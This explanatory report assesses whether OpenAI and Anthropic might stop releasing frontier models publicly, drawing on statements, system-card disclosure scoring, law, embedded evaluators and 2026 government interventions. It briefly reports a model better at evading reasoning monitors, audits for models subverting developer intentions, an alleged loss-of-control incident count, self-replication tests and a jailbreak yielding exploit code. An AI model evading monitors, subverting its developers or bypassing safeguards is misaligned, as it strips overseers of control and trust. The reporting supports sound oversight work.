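Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted limits on how capable a superintelligence could become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their two principles are that the limits should rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

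Neither principle determines who may use a model, so the proposal gets no release code. The two men also praised commercial competition for giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI used a similar argument for public release in 2023, and it would be hard to reconcile with a plan to keep the best models for its own staff. According to Infocom, the two men did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have.

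Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Amodei presented proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* mentions an Anthropic proposal for a safety law that would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. A law with so high a threshold would affect few ordinary product launches.

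### Disagreement from Nvidia and Meta

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives" in an interview with CBS News. He later called such fears a distraction but also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use for training and public services, so it would lose business from a slowdown in either.

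In his July 2025 letter "Personal Superintelligence", Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, and contrasted this with companies that, in his account, would direct it centrally. But he also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced.

These objections affect what OpenAI and Anthropic can do, because a company that keeps its best models for itself loses more customers if a rival is still willing to sell its own. This is one reason leaders have asked for rules that bind everyone. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026) described executives and researchers who thought they couldn't safely slow the race alone and wanted governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint.

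### Slowing development and ending release

A call to slow development is different from a call to end public release, and the two policies can have opposite effects on a company's internal lead. If a company's staff get each new model 56 days before the public, and its models improve by 14 ECI points a year, its internal lead is about 2.1 points. If the company halves the speed of its research and keeps the 56-day delay, the lead falls to about 1.1 points. The public waits longer for each improvement but still gets all of them. If the company instead stops releasing models and continues its research at full speed, the lead grows to about 16 points within a year.

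Calls for pacing can still lead to an end of public release in some circumstances. Most obviously, a company that had already trained a model when the limit took effect could keep using it internally, without releasing it, while waiting for the safety milestone. Pachocki's proposal leaves less room for this than a limit on launches would, because he wants developers to stop before they cross the line. But until developers agree on where the line is, nobody can tell which existing models it would affect.

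A safety condition can also prevent release permanently. If a company says it will release a model once it can reliably monitor the model's reasoning, but monitoring gets worse with each generation, the condition may never be met. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite reporting that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

### What the companies released in the next 90 days

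An alarmed reader would predict that, after each gloomy or restrictive statement, the company would not launch a better public model in the next 90 days. The 2026 record allows eight tests of this prediction, counting the February warnings once for each company.

| Date | Statement | Code | Next better public model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Staff warnings, OpenAI | None | GPT-5.4 | 21 |
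| 12 February | Staff warnings, Anthropic | None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 63 |
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Conditional | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI on pacing development | None | GPT-6 Astra | 16 |
| 6 September | Pachocki calls racing at all costs "absurd" | None | GPT-6.2 Astra | 72 |
| 8 September | Three Anthropic researchers' warnings | None | Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 |
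| 12 September | Amodei on pacing the frontier | None | Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Conditional | GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 |

A reader who took all eight statements as signs that public release was ending would have been wrong every time. Six of the statements weren't about release, so the coding rule would have prevented most of these mistakes. Anthropic's April statement was accurate about Mythos Preview, but it would have been wrong to apply it to every later model.

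Statements that pointed towards release were more accurate, and all three were followed by a release. GPT-4 came out 18 days after OpenAI's 2023 essay. Anthropic said on 28 May that it would offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, and did so 12 days later. OpenAI gave an assurance in September that more models would come soon, and a release followed 50 days later.

However, the 90-day test was far too easy to pass. Between February and November 2026, neither company went 90 days without launching a better public model, so a statement made on any day in that period would have passed, whatever it said. The test shows that alarmed readers were wrong, but it doesn't show that leaders' statements help predict releases.

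The length of the wait is a slightly better measure. After the gloomy statements, the next launch came an average of 40 days later at OpenAI and 48 days later at Anthropic. From a randomly chosen day between 5 February and each company's November launch, the average wait was 31 days at OpenAI and 34 at Anthropic. The difference is probably a coincidence of timing, because three of the eight statements came within two weeks of the September launches, when a long wait was likely regardless of what anyone said. For example, Altman warned that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" in the same week that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

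Companies can also narrow a promise before they carry it out. In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November admitted assessors from four organisations. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thought only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. A developer could narrow a promise of public release in the same way, by offering a product that runs its best model only on tasks the developer chooses.

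### How far to trust the November statements

Both OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development in the autumn of 2026, and both then launched better models. Applying the rule of succession to these two cases gives an estimate that 75% of companies that continue releasing models make such calls. Even if every company that ended release had first called for slower development, such a call would raise the odds that a company is ending release by only a third.

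A report that staff are debating internal-only use deserves more weight, but there has been only one, so the likelihood ratio is a guess. A company preparing to end public release would probably have such a debate, and in a year with so many leaks, journalists might hear of it in 60% to 80% of cases. A company that planned to continue releasing models could have the same debate after a summer of security incidents, perhaps in 20% to 40% of cases. The ratio is then between 1.5 and 4, which would raise a 5% chance that public release will end to between 7% and 17%.

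It is too early to add the November statements to the table, because their 90-day periods end between 16 and 28 February 2027. If OpenAI's next launch follows the company's median gap between launches, it will come on about 12 January. Even that launch would provide little evidence about the models Mills's sources had in mind unless the released model matched them in capability.

A change in a company's official wording would be a more serious warning sign than another anonymous account. Observers can compare each new version of a company's policy with the last to see whether it has removed the stated aim of deploying more capable models or added rules for using a model internally for an unlimited time. Either edit would expose the company to questions from customers and investors, which an executive's gloomy interview does not.

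## Changes in what developers disclose about their models

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, the computing power used to train it and nearly everything about its training data. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The public could use the company's best model, but knew less about how it was built than about how GPT-3 was built.

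A decline in disclosure could be a warning that public release is ending. A company that uses a model only in-house doesn't have to persuade customers that the model works and is reasonably safe, and it may want to hide its lead from rivals. But developers have often released models while telling the public little about them, and in 2026 Anthropic disclosed a great deal about a model it was withholding.

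### Late and missing documents

Three releases in 2025 drew complaints about late or missing model documentation. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. The problem continued into 2026, when OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

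In each case, people could already use the model. The missing documents suggest that the companies were in a hurry or took a narrow view of which models needed a card. Neither explanation suggests that they were moving away from public release, and a hurried launch is, if anything, a sign that a company still wants customers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from several American universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. It covers the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and effects. One criterion, for example, is whether a company names its five main sources for each way it acquires data.

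For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked the companies to report on their own practices, but for six, including Anthropic, the team collected the information itself. The companies could clarify their practices before the team settled the scores.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Since 2024, Anthropic's score had fallen by 5 points, Google's by 6 and OpenAI's by 14.

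Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024, the index's researchers began asking companies for reports, and companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 criteria. In 2025, the researchers changed the criteria and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) therefore advises caution in interpreting the fall. But some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

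All three leading developers scored lower in 2025, but each released a series of better models in 2026. Treating the lower scores as a sign that public release was ending would have been a false alarm. Wan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that large AI companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

The index is also slow. The 2025 edition took a year to produce, and its results were still the latest available to Exame in October 2026. Between one edition and the next, a developer could confirm a better model and withhold it for 180 days, which would meet the standard definition of an ending.

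### Scoring documents by what they contain

An observer can follow disclosure more closely by scoring each system card when it comes out. Page counts can mislead, although they take no judgement to collect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages. Its section on internal deployment, on page 7, takes up less than a page, while its section on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, takes up 28. If OpenAI doubled the monitorability section and deleted the one on internal deployment, the card would be much longer but reveal less about what staff were using.

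The checklist below has seven items. For each item, a document gets two points for the specific information in the second column, one point for a general or partial account, and none for leaving the item out. For the last item, the document gets one point if it comes out within 30 days of the model's public launch, or of its announcement if there is no public launch.

| Item | Two points for | GPT-4 report | Mythos Preview card | GPT-6.2 card |
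|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Main sources and amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computing power | Amount used in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability results | Scores on a range of benchmarks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measured results for the main risks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Outside tests | Named testers and their findings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Internal use | Starting date and how staff use the model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
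| Days from launch to publication | Publication on the same day | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total out of 14** | | **8** | **11** | **10** |

The GPT-4 report gets one point for dangerous capabilities because it relied mostly on examples of harmful answers. It gets two points for outside tests because it named the tester, the Alignment Research Center, and reported that GPT-4 had been ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources in the Center's tests.

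OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement tests. According to thezvi, it also includes outside results that sometimes differ from OpenAI's own. For example, OpenAI found little change in the model's biological capabilities since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements. OpenAI's results alone would not have shown this disagreement.

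On internal use, the Mythos Preview card scores higher because it gives the date when Anthropic's staff widely began using an early version. The GPT-6.2 card gets one point because thezvi's summary of its internal deployment section gives no starting date. The day after publishing the card, OpenAI added that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. This describes the company's procedures but doesn't show when its staff got a particular model.

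These scores involve judgement, and two careful readers could easily disagree by a point or two, so the one-point difference between the 2026 cards is too small to rank them. Both cards contain more information about risks and internal use than the GPT-4 report does, but none of the three documents gives the amount of computing power used.

Totals can also hide the most relevant change. If OpenAI's next card left out internal deployment, its total would fall only from 10 to 9, and a point gained on another item would offset that drop. An observer should therefore compare each item with the same item in the developer's previous card.

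All three documents get full marks for speed, but that score measures only how soon they appeared after a launch or announcement. Measured from the start of internal use, the delay was about six months for GPT-4 and 42 days for Mythos Preview. Tracking this longer delay would show whether a developer was using its models internally for longer and longer before telling anyone.

Cards also change after publication. thezvi reports that on launch day OpenAI edited the GPT-6.2 card's wording on self-improvement. In his paraphrase, the wording changed from something that was coming to something that might happen someday. The card has a change log, but observers should still save dated copies, because a log may describe an edit without showing the old text.

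### Full documents for models the public can't use

The Mythos Preview card is the clearest case of a developer disclosing more about a model while releasing it less widely. Anthropic published 244 pages about a model the public couldn't use. OpenAI also published a card for GPT-5.6 during the model's restricted preview, and described it as a detailed report on its safety work. OpenAI listed five main points for that card and six for the later version, published for the public launch.

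OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. In a newspaper interview, Saachi Jain explained the decision to withhold the model, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), but her public statement contained no test scores.

Developers have published detailed documents about both a restricted model (Mythos Preview) and a public one (GPT-6.2). OpenAI gave few details about both a model it released (GPT-4) and one it withheld (GPT-6.1 Astra). Four cases can't rule out a link between disclosure and release, but they show that one can't be reliably inferred from the other.

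A company also has good reasons to be open about a model it isn't selling. It has to justify the decision not to sell to its customers and investors, and its partners need to know the risks. Admitting faults may also lose it less business, because customers can't cancel orders for a product they were never offered. A developer moving towards internal-only models might therefore publish more about them for a while.

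Boston 25 News reports that many of OpenAI's known security incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, involved internal models that the company had never planned to release. In September, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had not disclosed incidents as fast as it would have liked. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That number is the state's allegation, but if it is roughly right, the best-known incidents are a small part of the total.

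### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish information about their most capable models. New York's RAISE Act has very similar provisions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A code of practice under the European Union's AI Act sets out how developers who sign it can comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Kwon and Casper examined which of these duties apply to a model that its developer never releases outside the company. The table follows their analysis of the law as of January 2026.

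| Duty | Applies if only staff use the model? | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: transparency report before deployment | No | The public |
| California and New York: framework for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | The public |
| California and New York: quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Yes | Regulators |
| California and New York: report on a critical safety incident | Yes | Regulators |
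| EU code: detailed report on each model | No | Regulators |
| EU code: general safety and security framework | Yes | Regulators |
| EU code: report on a serious incident | Yes | Regulators |

Both state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A developer that stopped selling to the public and served only fifty vetted companies would probably still have to publish a transparency report for each new model. It would be exempt only if it kept the model in-house. Outsiders would then have to rely on the developer's published framework, which must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks from internal use but need not list its internal models.

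Regulators would know more than the public, but perhaps not much more. The states require summaries of internal risk assessments but not the test data behind them, and neither law provides a way to verify the summaries independently. Kwon and Casper note that regulators also can't tell on their own which internal systems exist. They often have to rely on the company to learn which documents to demand. New York partly solves this by making large developers register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their models.

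A federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the same problem to a greater degree. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years by running a powerful internal system without reporting it, and the government might find out only from a whistleblower.

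California gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must offer them an anonymous way to report concerns and update them monthly on any investigation. New York's law has no equivalent. Employees of any company would also have to recognise that an internal use was a problem, which is harder because neither state defines "extensive" internal use.

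Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models depends on how courts and regulators read it. The Act applies to systems that a developer puts into service "for own use", and under one of its recitals (explanatory passages), a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once it is part of such a system. Kwon and Casper think most internal models in operational use would be covered for this reason. But they find that regulators would mainly get a high-level framework for a purely internal model, because the code requires the detailed report only for models placed on the market.

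These laws reduce what an observer can learn from an ordinary system card, because a developer that must publish a report whenever it deploys a model will do so whether or not it plans to continue public releases. Voluntary details, such as the date when internal use began, are more informative. If a developer launches nothing, an observer learns no more from the absence of a new card than from the gap between launches.

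### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. The nearest equivalent in AI is voluntary. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will study its internal models and safeguards. According to ITPro, the company said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies.

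Six people from Apollo Research will work within OpenAI for four months. thezvi quotes the four claims they will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run.

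Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports, one on internal deployment. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can say so.

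Transluce, by contrast, can't publish results about internal-only models, which someone watching for an end to public release most needs to know about. In a second assessment, planned for early 2027, Transluce would get information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. That information could be more useful than another set of scores, if OpenAI allowed Transluce to publish it.

Critics mainly complain that this falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the companies' own announcements describe these restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that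 METR's assessment would be narrower than METR proposed in October.

If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. This rule could discourage employees from reporting that OpenAI is using a much stronger model than it has disclosed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

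The complaints have more force because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

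Longer access would probably help. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed important details, Mother Jones reports. Apollo's four months are a clear improvement, even with a restricted list of contacts. thezvi also considers the four projects worthwhile, but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

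### How much weight a change in disclosure deserves

A general decline in disclosure is weak evidence that a developer is ending incremental public releases. The Transparency Index recorded a decline at all three leading developers, and all three continued releasing models, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.25, the same as for announcing a withheld model. The ratio could be below 1 if some developers publish more as they withdraw their models.

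It would be a stronger warning if a developer stopped reporting on internal use after doing so in earlier cards. This might happen in half of endings and in 10% to 20% of other cases, which would give a likelihood ratio between 2.5 and 5 and raise the chance of an ending from 5% to between 12% and 21%. These figures are guesses, because no leading developer's record provides a count to support them. A company might also cut the section for an innocent reason, such as moving the material into a separate risk report, so an observer should check there first.

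How early a warning comes depends on the document. A system card usually appears at launch, so a change in one could come months before a later model passes day 180. Apollo's findings on internal deployment may not appear until spring 2027. California's regulators get summaries every quarter, but these are confidential, so outsiders get a warning only if the state shares what it has learned.

Anyone can score a system card in an afternoon, but it is harder to notice when a developer says nothing about a model whose existence it has never confirmed. A company could keep publishing excellent cards for its public models without disclosing a better one, and its score on the checklist would not change.

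Companies can easily lengthen a model card and gain points on the checklist by adding selected benchmark results. Findings from named outside testers are harder to fake, especially if the testers can publish without the company's approval. A starting date for internal use is difficult to check, but an incident report, a court document or a former employee's account could contradict a false one.

Disclosure also overlaps with several other indicators. The date in the Mythos Preview card is evidence of openness, and it is also the basis for estimating Anthropic's internal lead. If such dates disappeared, observers could no longer make that estimate, and the omission would itself be a warning sign, but they should count it only once. New disclosure laws or government secrecy orders could also change all three developers' documents at once, even if the companies' plans stayed the same.

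## Government approval, secrecy rules and staff moves

From 26 to 30 June 2026, the public could not use the newest flagship model from either Anthropic or OpenAI because of US government actions. The government had put Claude Fable 5 under export controls on 12 June, and then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. A government can therefore interrupt public release, and perhaps end it, even if the developers want to continue.

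Both models reached the public within weeks. Officials could also restrict a model through secrecy law, which might leave no public evidence. Staff moves between AI companies and government are easier to see but are a much weaker sign.

### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic received the order in a letter on 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and its restricted version, Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models on sale.

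The order was an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

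Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The department had previously claimed control over a model's weights or source code, but not over the model itself. It had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers.

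The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

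The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter made no such exception for Fable 5, so vetted organisations regained the less restricted version before the public regained any access. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

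On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research.

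Anthropic had warned that if the government made every developer withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak (a way round its safeguards), it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This fear is reasonable, since probably no current model can resist every jailbreak. But the government accepted a better classifier and a set of promises, which suggests it did not intend to apply such a strict standard.

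The standard definition of an ending also fails to account for models that are released and then withdrawn. Fable 5 was generally available for three days, which would have stopped the 180-day count even if the government had never let it return. An observer should therefore start a new count when a developer withdraws its best public model. In this case, day 180 would have been 9 December.

### The request to stagger GPT-5.6

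On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. She describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

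No known legal order required OpenAI to agree. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model's hacking abilities made it a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

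The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. An unsigned early draft would have made the process mandatory, and a later draft gave the government 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the agencies still had more than a month to finish the framework. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department send a letter forcing a rival's model off the market, so even a voluntary request would have been hard to refuse.

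Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. Stan, however, quotes Altman telling staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) also reports individual approval. If Altman's description is right, the government could effectively veto each customer, which goes well beyond testing a model before launch.

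The restriction ended on 9 July, when the administration approved a broad release. By then, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evaluated the model, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) reports that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval. Altman called it a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

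| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control letter to Anthropic | Voluntary request |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices, later joined by the commerce and treasury secretaries |
| Effect on the public | Lost the model three days after launch | Got the model 13 days late |
| Access meanwhile | None at first, then Mythos 5 for trusted partners | About 20 partners |
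| How it ended | Commerce withdrew the licence requirement | The administration approved a broad release |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

The two interventions may have affected the companies' internal leads differently. The order on Fable 5 also covered some of Anthropic's staff, so it may have slowed internal use too, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. OpenAI announced no limit on its own staff. If its internal models kept improving by 14 ECI points a year, the 13-day delay added about half a point to its internal lead.

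### What an intervention says about public release

The government intervened at two of the three leading developers in 2026, and both went on releasing models. Using the rule of succession, the estimated rate of intervention among developers that continue releasing models is 60%. Even if every ending followed an intervention, the likelihood ratio would therefore be only 1.67. The true ratio is probably lower, because a developer could stop public releases without government pressure. If only half of endings followed an intervention, the ratio would be 0.83, and an intervention would slightly lower the estimated chance of an ending.

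The length of a restriction is more informative. Every restriction that lasts 180 days must pass day 60, but neither of the two in June did. From those two cases, the rule of succession gives a 25% chance that a temporary restriction will pass day 60, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of 4. An observer who gave a new restriction a 5% chance of becoming an ending would raise that to 17% on day 60, with up to 120 days left. Two cases are very few, though, and both arose from the same concern about hacking, in the same month and under the same officials.

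The order limits the government's early access to 30 days but sets no deadline for moving a model from trusted partners to the public, so a model could stay with those partners indefinitely without anyone violating the order. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order also gives no criteria for choosing the partners. A new order removing the ban on mandatory licensing would be another public warning sign, and could come months before the government blocked a launch.

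### Testing by CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and got its present name in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with it since 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

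A developer can give CAISI a version of its model with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can measure what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. Officials from other agencies take part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Its members include the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but that TRAINS has not disclosed its benchmarks.

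Testing agreements are almost no evidence that public release is ending. All five companies have one, and all five were still offering models to the public. From those five cases, the rule of succession estimates that 86% of companies still releasing models publicly would have an agreement, so the likelihood ratio for having one is at most 1.17. A report that a company had submitted a particular model for testing might even suggest an upcoming launch, since the agreements are mainly for testing models before release.

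CAISI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 fed into a decision about who could use the model, although its developer had entered the process voluntarily. If several later models passed their tests and still did not get approval, that would be a stronger warning sign, because safety testing would no longer convincingly explain the delay.

### A framework the public cannot read

The Trump administration finished its voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but still had not published it by 13 October. That day, Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. His questions include which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

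This secrecy makes later launches harder to interpret. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders 13 days before its wider release, the same delay as for GPT-5.6. Outsiders can't tell whether Google chose this period for its own reasons or the framework encouraged it, so they can no longer reliably attribute a restriction to a company or the government.

But an unpublished framework is weak evidence that developers are ending incremental public releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched flagship models in November, when the framework had been in place for three months.

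Six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

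None of these reported commitments determines who may use a model. The auditors could still give some early warning if they had access to internal models and could publish their findings. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may let the companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. Such a body could delay all its members' launches at once by adopting a standard that none of their models met.

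### What secrecy law can do to a private model

US law gives the government several ways to restrict information, but none was written with a commercial AI model in mind.

Classification makes it illegal to share information with people who lack the right clearance. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced on the government's behalf. A model that a company trains with its own money and data doesn't obviously qualify. The government could make a future model eligible by paying for its training, buying it or taking control of it under a contract.

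Nuclear weapons are an exception because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about their design, and the government has long interpreted the act as covering work by private citizens. If a model could produce such designs, officials might use the act to demand restrictions, but the developer could respond by blocking answers on that subject and still releasing the model.

Executive Order 14409 classifies the process for testing a model's hacking abilities. A company might therefore learn that its model had crossed the NSA's threshold but not be free to explain how. Its public explanation for withholding the model could then become much vaguer, even though the model itself would not be secret.

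Export controls restrict who may receive an item but don't require anyone to hide it. However, as Fable 5 showed, an order covering only foreigners can remove a model from everyone if the developer can't tell which users are foreign. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Widespread nationality checks would let Americans keep using a model after such an order, but officials might issue orders more readily because each one would cause less disruption at home.

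The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the Patent Office to keep a patent application secret and withhold the patent if a defence agency finds that publication would harm national security. A secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An order can cover an invention that received no public money, and breaking one can lead to a prison sentence. In 1978, the computer scientist George Davida received an order covering a cipher device he had invented at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The government rescinded it within months, after the university protested.

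A company can avoid this law by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. An order on a training method also wouldn't obviously stop the company from selling access to the resulting model, because customers never see how the company trained it.

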